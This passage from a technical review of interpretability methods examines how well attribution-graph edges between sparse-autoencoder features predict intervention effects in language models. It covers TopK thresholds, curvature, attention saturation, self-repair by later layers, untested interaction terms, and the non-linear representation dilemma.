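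### Edges across a conversation

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests only the strongest edges in its graphs, which might be expected to pass a causal test most easily. The graphs cover whole conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The main method averages the residual stream over each turn and gives every turn one set of features. The researchers compared it with an ordinary autoencoder, which finds features for each token, and with a hybrid that finds features for both turns and tokens.

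The experiment used 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and features from layers 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each intervention pushed the upstream feature of one edge by one unit at every token of that feature's turn. Testing the 40 strongest edges in each graph, with three types of autoencoder, took 36,000 interventions.

Edge weights and measured effects nearly always had the same sign, and the paper calls their agreement in size substantial. Ordinary per-token features had the best rank correlations and the hybrid had the best linear correlations, while turn-averaged features did worse on both. The paper did not compare these edges with weak or randomly chosen ones.

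Agreement declined as conversations got longer. The researchers' explanation is that longer texts accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that a derivative misses. The mismatch between the edge weights and the one-unit pushes could also contribute, because the weights depend on the length of the turn as well as on the coefficient. Let $G$ be the predicted effect of pushing all $n$ tokens of a turn by one unit. For a turn-averaged feature with coefficient $a$, the edge weight is

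$$W = \frac{a}{n}\,G.$$

The experiment measures an estimate of $G$, not of $W$. If two edges have the same weight and the same coefficient, but one starts from a turn of 20 tokens and the other from a turn of 200, the second should have ten times the measured effect. Such differences are more likely in conversations with more turns. Multiplying each weight by $n/a$ before comparing it with the measured effect would remove this problem and let us check whether the absolute sizes match.

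### Edges drawn from geometry

Laptev and colleagues tested their cosine-based edges by removing the upstream feature and checking whether the downstream one switched off. They ran the test on Gemma 2 2B at layers 6, 12 and 18, using five random tokens from each of 35 web texts. At each token and layer, they sampled up to 25 active features, for at most 13,125 cases. For each feature, they took its best matches in the residual stream and the two blocks' outputs, and removed those that were active.

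Removing one of the five best matches at random succeeds much less often than removing the best match, so the ranking by cosine is informative even near the top. But this baseline includes the best match itself one time in five, and the other four are similar features too, so it doesn't control for the general effect of removing a feature. Removing an unrelated feature with the same coefficient would have shown how often that effect alone switches off the downstream feature.

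Removing one upstream feature had less effect when others were also active. This fits the idea that several sources feed the same downstream feature, in which case an edge can be real even if removing its upstream feature doesn't switch the downstream one off. For matches in the attention and MLP outputs, removing the best five together worked about as well as removing only the best one. Removing all five made a difference mainly where a source in the residual stream was active alongside one in the attention or MLP output.

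Their experiment starts from edges already identified by cosine similarity. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) first looked for strong effects and then checked whether cosine similarity would have identified them. They studied *triples* of features: a state feature in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature in that layer's MLP output, and a target feature in the residual stream after the layer. They collected candidate triples from 20 million tokens, keeping those whose features were active together often enough.

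To test a triple, they removed the update feature from the MLP output on tokens where the state and update features were both active, then recalculated the target feature's coefficient. They called an effect strong if the average change was at least two standard deviations of the target feature. For each triple, they also calculated the cosine between the state and target directions and the cosine between the update and target directions.

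| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate triples | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested | All | 30,000 highest-ranked |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5% of those tested) | 12,139 (40.5% of those tested) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect (2,254 of 3,211), compared with 14.5% of all candidates. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduced this rate only slightly, to 66.2%. But the 2,254 triples are only 6% of those with strong effects. Including triples with a high state–target cosine raises the share to 12%, so a graph that selected triples by either cosine would still omit 88% of those with strong effects.

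The update–target cosine did better in Gemma. Taking the top 30,000 candidates ranked by this cosine would have recovered 68.2% of the known strong effects, compared with 13.8% for the state–target cosine. The known effects come only from the 30,000 triples that Droste and colleagues tested, which ranked highest by how much the target's average coefficient depended on the combination of state and update features. They did not test the lower-ranked triples, so the share of strong effects that the update–target cosine would miss among all Gemma candidates is unknown.

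Droste and colleagues interpret the low cosines as evidence that the state and update features act together. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because it removes only the update feature. It also involves no further computation by the model. The MLP output goes straight into the residual stream, so removing an update feature with coefficient $a$ and direction $v$ changes the target feature's input by exactly

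$$-a\,e^{\top}v,$$

where $e$ is the direction that the target feature's encoder reads. This is the same situation as the direct edges that Ameisen and colleagues describe, which succeed by construction. It also applies to the MLP sources in Laptev and colleagues' test.

A strong effect can occur even when the cosine is low. The effect depends on the update feature's coefficient and on the direction that the target reads, which the cosine ignores. If the coefficient is 20 and $e^{\top}v$ is 0.3, removing the update feature lowers the target's input by 6. In Pythia, only the 100 features with the largest inputs stay active at each token, so a smaller drop may switch the target off completely. All of this can happen without the state feature. Showing that the state feature matters would require removing the update feature both with and without the state feature present, then comparing the effects.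 Several triples can also share the same update and target features, so 38,125 triples may represent far fewer separate edges.

The threshold of two standard deviations can also be a small change, because most features are inactive on most tokens. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.03. A 6% fall in its active value would then count as strong, and switching it off would be a change of 32 standard deviations.

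In a smaller experiment on Pythia, Droste and colleagues did let the change pass through the model's own computation. They removed state features and measured the response of update features in the next layer's MLP output. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% passed the threshold, with a median effect of 40.6 standard deviations. The state before the layer clearly influences the MLP's output. However, they don't report what happens after removing an unrelated feature, in either this experiment or the main one, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature or would follow any removal of similar size.

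Graphs built from weights can also join features that are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct weights of 1,000 features from their 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, many joined features that were never active together. Such an edge would pass a test that switches the upstream feature on artificially, but it probably has no effect in ordinary use.

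All of these experiments remove, reverse or push individual features, so they don't test the links that Huang and Hahn propose. None of them transplants a learned subspace from a donor run, reads a linked subspace in the next layer, and compares the result with random subspaces. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri came closer when they compared correlated and random edges, but they copied whole residual stream activations rather than a learned subspace.

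### What the strongest edges hide

Droste and colleagues' Pythia results show that testing only the strongest edges can be misleading. Of the triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7, 70% had strong effects, so a researcher who tested only those might consider the graph fairly reliable. Only 14% of the triples below that cut-off had strong effects, but there were far more of these triples, and they accounted for 35,871 of the 38,125 strong effects.

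Attribution graphs have even more weak edges. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the graph of one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges before pruning and about 110,000 afterwards. Forty edges are a tiny share of such a graph, and the accuracy of the strongest edges doesn't show how many of the others are false. A weak edge may predict a small effect where there is none, or have the wrong sign, and many weak edges together can make up much of a feature's input.

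Testing only strong edges can also make a graph look worse than it is, because the correlation between weights and effects can be low when all the effects are nearly equal. The same weights might still separate strong effects from weak ones very well. Adding weak edges to the sample would raise the correlation without making any single prediction more accurate, so correlations are hard to compare between tests that choose their edges differently.

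A better sample would include edges from every range of weights, along with many pairs of features that the graph doesn't connect. The unconnected pairs are needed to estimate how many edges are missing. If none of 300 randomly chosen unconnected pairs shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. If the graph has 100,000 unconnected pairs, up to 1,000 edges could be missing. Even this sample covers only features in the dictionary, because an experimenter can't switch off a feature that the transcoder never learned. In *DifFRACT*'s image graphs, error nodes supplied about 30% of the target's input.

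## Why predictions fail: thresholds, curvature and compensation

An edge's weight can mispredict the effect of an intervention even when the edge is real. The weight is a slope at the base state, but a transplant or removal is usually a large change. A change that large may switch a feature on or off, move along a curved part of the response, or shift attention. Later components may also offset the change before it reaches the output. These causes produce different measurements, so an experimenter can usually tell which one is responsible.

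### Features that switch on and off

In the three-coordinate layer from earlier, $g_2 = \max(0, h_2 - 1.5)$, and the derivative at the base state is 0. Doubling the transplanted change takes $h_2$ from 0 to 2, so $g_2$ rises to 0.5 although the derivative predicts no change. When $h_2$ starts above the threshold, the derivative overestimates the effect of removing it. At $h_2 = 2$ the slope is 1, so the predicted drop in $g_2$ is 2, but $g_2$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.

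Sparse autoencoders add thresholds that the model doesn't have. The encoder gives every feature a score, and a selection rule turns some of the scores into coefficients. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive score, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest positive scores and sets all other coefficients to zero, so a feature can switch off just because another feature's score has risen. The public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

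In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li reports that zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection of features in 74 to 89% of cases on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared size of the coefficient change.

A feature's *margin* is how far its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before it enters or leaves. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest score, then

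$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\,0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is selected}\\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\,0) & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

An attribution graph predicts a change $\widehat{\Delta p}$ in the scores from the derivatives $EJD$. The usual rule applies this change only to the features that were active before the intervention. Li proposes a *margin graph*, which applies it to all features and then selects again:

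$$\hat z^{\text{standard}} = z + S\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z^{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Here $z$ contains the coefficients before the intervention, and $S$ sets the entries for unselected features to zero.

Suppose $k = 2$ and four features have scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. The second feature has a margin of 0.1 and the third a margin of −0.1. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8, so the second feature's coefficient drops from 3 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 2.9. The standard rule predicts only that the second coefficient falls to 2.8, which gives a relative error of 0.97. Selecting the top two features again from the new scores gives exactly the right coefficients.

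Li proves that the margin graph is exact, barring ties, if the model's block is affine along the intervention, meaning that its output changes in a straight line. The predicted scores are then the true scores, and applying the selection rule to them gives the true coefficients. Real blocks aren't affine, but reapplying the selection rule still removes most of the error. The table shows the median relative error for layers 3 to 4 of Pythia-70M. The ReLU autoencoders come from a version of the model trained on deduplicated text.

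| Upstream coefficient multiplied by | TopK, standard | TopK, selecting again | ReLU, standard | ReLU, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

ReLU features also switch on and off. Removing an upstream feature moved at least one downstream score across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU coefficient grows gradually from zero, whereas a TopK coefficient jumps straight to the cut-off.

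The error for TopK at a factor of 0.9 is low partly because it is a median. An intervention of that size changed the selection in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases, so the median case had no jump to predict. The standard rule presumably still fails badly when the selection does change.

When Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard rule (0.670 against 0.631). It was also slower than rerunning the block, taking 10.3 milliseconds rather than 2.93 for 48 interventions on a data-centre graphics processor. Recomputing is therefore better for anyone who needs only the new coefficients. The margins are more useful for diagnosis, since a predicted score change larger than a feature's margin means the feature may switch.

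Ordinary attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are active by default but suppressed by features for familiar people and topics. When a question is about a familiar person, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because they are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known names with prompts about unknown names and looking at the features active on at least one prompt in a pair.

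### Curvature and the size of the intervention

Normalisation can make a layer's response nonlinear even without thresholds. Suppose the layer divides the state by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the first coordinate, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), and the second normalised coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1 even though its input is still 4. An attribution graph keeps the divisor at 5 and predicts that this coordinate stays at 0.8. A linear prediction from the full derivative includes the effect of the changing length but overshoots, giving 1.088.

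The curve from attention scores to attention weights can bend much more sharply. With two tokens to attend to, a score difference of 6 gives the favoured token a weight of 0.998. Lowering the difference by 8 reduces that weight to 0.12, but the derivative predicts a drop of only 0.02 because the curve is almost flat (saturated) at the starting point. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that this saturation causes attribution patching to miss many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They instead recompute the attention weights exactly with the transplanted query or key and use the derivative only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs.

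Kramár and colleagues also describe errors that arise when two routes nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. To find such cases, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer removed at a time, then average the absolute values. A component whose estimate changes sharply when one layer is left out probably has cancelling routes.

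Small interventions reduce the error from curvature. If moving the state by a distance $r$ changes the Jacobian by at most $Lr$, the error in the predicted score of feature $j$ is at most

$$\tfrac12\,L\,\lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the change in the upstream state and $e_j$ is the direction that the feature's encoder reads. Halving the intervention quarters this bound but only halves the effect itself, so the relative error should roughly halve. The TopK errors after selecting again fit this pattern. Changes of 100%, 50% and 10% in the upstream coefficient gave errors of 0.121, 0.042 and 0.010.

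Averaging derivatives along the path of the intervention, as integrated gradients do, confirms that curvature causes the remaining error. In autoencoders that Li trained, using five derivatives per intervention and then redoing the selection reduced the median error from 0.017 to less than 0.00001.

However, predictions that hold for small interventions can fail for large ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) gradually moved a layer 1 activation of GPT-2 small towards another activation. The last layer hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly. The change was steepest after a distance of about 21 on average, roughly halfway to the other activation. These plateaus were more pronounced around real activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance. A derivative taken on a plateau correctly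 predicts the small effect of a small change, but it is almost useless for predicting the effect of a transplant that moves the activation off the plateau. The measurements span the whole network, so individual edges between neighbouring layers may behave more smoothly.

An experimenter can detect both problems by transplanting several fractions of the donor–base difference, as in the partial transplants described earlier, and dividing each effect by its fraction. If the response is linear, this ratio is the same for every fraction. A gradual change in the ratio suggests curvature, and a sudden jump suggests a threshold. If only the smallest fractions match the prediction, the edge weight is the correct slope for small changes but a poor predictor of the effect of removing the feature.

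### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attended to the source of that information. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but doesn't show that the model found that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

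A test that keeps attention fixed can't reveal this omission, because it also excludes effects that pass through changes in attention. Transplanting the state at the first "Aunt" once with attention fixed and once with it recomputed would show how much of the effect depends on those changes.

Adding the missing edges isn't straightforward, because attention depends on two positions at once. Leaving out bias terms, the score between a query position with state $x_i$ and a key position with state $x_j$ is $x_i^{\top}\Omega x_j$, where $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If the two states change by $a$ and $b$, the score changes by

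$$a^{\top}\Omega x_j + x_i^{\top}\Omega b + a^{\top}\Omega b.$$

The last term appears only when both states change, so it can't belong to an edge from either state alone. Ameisen and colleagues suggest assigning weights to pairs of features, one at each position. With 100 active features per position, that makes 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of positions.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reduce the number of terms by splitting $\Omega$ into its singular vectors:

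$$x_i^{\top}\Omega x_j = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(x_i^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_j).$$

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella discard the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less, which usually leaves 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, $u_k$ at the query position and $v_k$ at the key position. This gives edges from earlier heads to a later head's attention score from a single ordinary run. Intervening on these edges generally affected the model's performance on the two-name task.

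The method leaves out MLPs, and it discards every term that lowers the score, so it can miss heads that steer attention away from a token. Its weights also describe the score before the softmax, so when a head is saturated, a large contribution to the score may hardly change where the head attends.

### Compensation by later components

An intervention may change the downstream node exactly as predicted and still barely affect the output, because later components offset the change. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues discovered it in GPT-2 small when they disabled the three heads that copy the correct name. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead.

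In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but the model in this study was trained without it.

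In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and measured self-repair on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

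Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If removing a head changes its direct contribution by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ and changes the divisor from $s$ to $s'$, and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

With a logit of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio $s/s'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor restores more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

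Compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored 0.55 logits, so the output was slightly better than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Measuring the change in output would therefore suggest that the same kind of head is useless in the small model and important in the large one.

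Most of the difference came from heads that suppress the answer. In the small model, these heads normally lower the correct name's advantage by about 1.1 logits, but they lower it less when the name's signal weakens. In the large model, they normally lower it by only 0.2 logits, so weakening the signal can remove little suppression.

This suggests that some compensation is just an inhibitory connection that was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and they varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its ordinary value, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value from the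 opposite statement. They propose that a later component $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

to the verdict. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component counteracts the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the effects at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

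If the response is a straight line, the derivative describes it, and a graph that includes the inhibitory route will predict the small change in the output. A backup that switches on only after damage would be harder to predict. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant in this sense. That description may be compatible with a linear response. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes nothing in an ordinary run and 2 when the signal is removed, so it looks dormant even though its response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so their results don't rule out true backups elsewhere.

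Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each candidate head twice, first from the intact model and then after removing the three main heads. A backup's effect is larger the second time. Ranking heads by this increase placed a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. When they instead started by removing three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. Researchers need to know the main heads already to use it.

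To check whether compensation explains a weak effect on the output, an experimenter can repeat the intervention while holding the suspected later components at their base values. If the effect returns, the edge was real and changes in those components were offsetting its effect.

Offsetting can begin as early as the next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The pattern was absent in untrained models and in GPT-2, on which much of this research relies. Interventions showed that the later layer corrects more when the earlier one writes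 more. As with the two-direction layer described earlier, an experimenter has to measure the later layer's update to see this response.

### Predicting the next layer but not the output

Better predictions of the next layer's features can give worse predictions of the output. Li removed features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form, such as "is" over "are". Li then tried to reproduce each change by writing the predicted layer 4 coefficients into the model. Over 4,893 interventions, the changes produced with the standard rule's coefficients were off by 0.146 logits on average, and those produced with the margin graph's were off by 0.285. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237.

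The explanation lies in the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose an autoencoder has two perpendicular features and keeps only whichever is stronger, and an intervention changes the activation from (1, 0.98) to (0.98, 1).

| | Activation | Rebuilt from features | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0.98) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.98) |
| After | (0.98, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.98, 0) |

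The activation has hardly changed, but one feature has replaced the other, and the residual has changed by almost as much in the opposite direction. Li's experiment wrote in the new coefficients but kept the old residual. Here that would give (0, 1) + (0, 0.98) = (0, 1.98), far from the true activation, even though the coefficients are exactly right. The standard rule misses the swap and predicts that the first coefficient falls to 0.98, which gives (0.98, 0.98), close to the true activation.

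In the public TopK autoencoders, the median change from features entering and leaving the active set was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change, and the residual cancelled the excess. Much of what the margin graph predicts so well is therefore a change in which features the autoencoder uses to describe the activation. The model has no such switch, because it uses the whole activation, including the residual.

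The same problem affects predictions that pass through several layers of features. Li predicted the coefficients at layer 4, rebuilt the activation change from them and used it to predict the following layer. The relative error was 0.884 with the standard rule and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 with a single derivative through both blocks, which doesn't convert the change into features in between.

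For testing an edge between two features, the best measurement is usually the downstream feature's score before selection. The edge weight predicts this score, and the score doesn't jump when a competing feature overtakes it. Measuring the coefficient as well shows whether the feature switched on or off. To test whether the model's own computation responds to the upstream feature, the experimenter should measure the next layer's update along a fixed direction, which doesn't depend on the autoencoder's selection rule. The output is the right place to test a claim about behaviour, but a small change there can't refute an edge unless the experimenter has also checked for compensation.

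## Whether the tests single out one graph

A graph passes all the tests described so far if its predicted effects match the measured ones, control subspaces have no comparable effect, and no part has a larger effect than the whole. Passing rules out graphs that predict different effects for the same interventions, but not graphs that differ only in their predictions for other interventions, or graphs with different nodes that pass equally well. There are two arguments that such graphs are common, one about the internal states an experiment reaches and the other about how freely researchers may choose the nodes.

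### Interactions that single changes miss

Most experiments change one site at a time, and Kadu and colleagues argue that this leaves some interactions untested. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of an upstream site A and a downstream site B, each summarised by one number, with base values $a_0$ and $b_0$. Suppose B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. The argument then runs as follows:

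1. An experiment can distinguish two formulas for the model's output only if it reaches a state where they give different values.
2. Transplanting A and letting B recompute reaches only states where $b = ma + c$.
3. Transplanting B leaves A unchanged, so it reaches only states where $a = a_0$.
4. The term $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero in all of these states.
5. Adding any multiple of this term to a formula therefore gives a rival that fits every single-site result equally well.

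In the small model used earlier to compare read, write and clamp tests, $g_1 = 2h_1$ and the base state is $h_1 = 1$, $g_1 = 2$. The term is then $(h_1 - 1)(g_1 - 2h_1)$.

| Run | $h_1$ | $g_1$ | $y = g_1$ | $y = g_1 + (h_1-1)(g_1-2h_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transplant $h_1$, recompute $g_1$ | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Write 6 into $g_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Transplant $h_1$, hold $g_1$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
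| Set both | 3 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The two formulas agree in the first three rows, so read and write tests can't separate them. A clamp test can, because it measures a direct effect instead of a total one and so covers a third line of states. But the interaction $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)(b - b_0)$ is zero on all three lines, so running all three kinds of test can still miss an interaction. Detecting this interaction requires setting both sites to new values chosen independently.

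Kadu and colleagues measure the problem as the share of coefficients left undetermined in a cubic formula, which is built from products of at most three of the sites' values. With two sites, a cubic formula has 10 coefficients. Along each line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients, and one of them (the value at the base state) is common to both lines. The two lines therefore fix 4 + 3 = 7 of the 10 coefficients, leaving 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, the five lines fix only 16 of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Adding clamp tests in the two-site case leaves one coefficient undetermined, or 10%.

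These shares apply only to straight-line edges. If the edge passes through a normalisation, the simplest polynomial term that single changes miss has degree five. If it passes through a softmax, single changes don't completely miss any term.

In trained models, the states scatter around the lines, so single changes always provide some evidence about a cubic term, though it can be very weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each using two attention blocks with one number summarising each block. They calculated the missed term for each run from the internal states alone. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when both sites changed than when only one did. Some random cubic terms also reach ratios near ten, but in 180 runs the missed term had a higher ratio than 95% of the random terms.

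Many of these runs share prompts, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data. The result shows how poorly single changes would detect such an interaction if it existed, but not whether the models contain one.

The comparison between single and joint changes also depends on both covering the same range. When they did, joint changes seemed to give unusually weak evidence about some cubic term in 9 of the runs. The number was initially 105, when the single changes went beyond the base and donor values by half the distance between them and the joint changes used only the donor values.

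### The four-point contrast

An experimenter can measure an interaction without knowing its formula. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the output when A is set to $u$ and B to $v$, and let 0 stand for a site's base value. Measured alone, B's effect is $Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)$. Once A has changed, it is $Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the four-point contrast,

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

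If the output is a sum of one term for each site, the contrast is zero. For $y = h_1 + g_1$, changing $h_1$ from 1 to 3 and $g_1$ from 2 to 6 gives 9 − 5 − 7 + 3 = 0. For $y = h_1 g_1$, the same changes give 18 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 8, which is the difference between the two effects of $g_1$ found earlier, 12 and 4. The second formula in the table above also has a contrast of 8, so the contrast detects an interaction but doesn't identify its form.

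The 2.62% reported earlier for GPT-2 small comes from this calculation. Site A was one of four S-Inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, and site B was one of three Name Movers, which copy the correct name to the output. Kadu and colleagues computed the contrast at 256 joint settings for each pair of heads. In the median run, its root mean square across these settings was 0.007 logits. This average hides some larger values. The largest contrast in each run had a median of 17.4% of the Name Mover's typical effect.

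The replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. It required the typical contrast to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, in at least seven templates. The contrast met both limits in all eight. However, the first limit was easy to meet because it was more than ten times the median already observed. The second was stricter, but the full range in the first experiment was about 6.5 times the typical effect. If that ratio holds for the new prompts, the observed 0.5 to 0.9% of the range is about 3 to 6% of the typical effect.

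The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. Kadu and colleagues used four early heads with no known role in the task in place of the S-Inhibition heads. Their plan required at least 90% of runs in each group to have a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise. All 281 runs for the S-Inhibition heads met this threshold, but only 111 of the 268 control runs did. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

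The experiment also doesn't test the edge between the two heads. S-Inhibition heads work by changing where a Name Mover attends, and hence what it writes, but the experimenter fixes what it writes. A small contrast means only that the two heads' contributions to the output are nearly additive, for the tested heads and settings in one small model.

A cubic fitted to single changes could not replace the extra runs. It predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero would have given an error of 0.01.

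How much this matters depends on the graph's purpose. Kadu and colleagues had also predicted that a circuit found with one kind of intervention would become much less faithful under another, but the results didn't meet their criterion. They point out that a circuit is a set of components, while the ambiguity concerns the formula that connects them. The argument is a bigger problem for a graph that attaches weights to its edges and reuses them after several changes than for one that only lists edges.

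### A map that stores the answers

In the argument from interactions, the nodes are fixed in advance, but distributed alignment search learns them by rotating the activation space. The theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function $\phi$ in place of the rotation. The researcher could apply $\phi$ to the base and donor states, copy some coordinates of the transformed donor state into the transformed base state, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get the altered state.

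Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes a match meaningless if nothing limits $\phi$. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
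4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works like a lookup table. By the second assumption, a state identifies the input that produced it, so the map can store the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the input's identity in a spare one. A transplant combines the donor's value of the variable with the base input's identity. If both inputs have the same value, the combination is the base state, and the network already answers correctly. If the values differ, no input produces that combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any unused state. By the third assumption, there is a state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give, and $\phi^{-1}$ sends the combination there.

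Every transplant then gives the expected answer, because the map selects a state that the network turns into that answer. The same construction works for algorithms with quite different arrows between their variables, so a perfect match is no evidence for any particular arrow.

The assumptions are mostly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding, and the third can fail in principle when the vocabulary is very large. A more practical limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples.

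The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss a variable the network stores in a non-linear way, but with an unrestricted map, researchers will find any variable they look for. There is no agreed rule for how complex a map to allow.

### Untrained networks as a control

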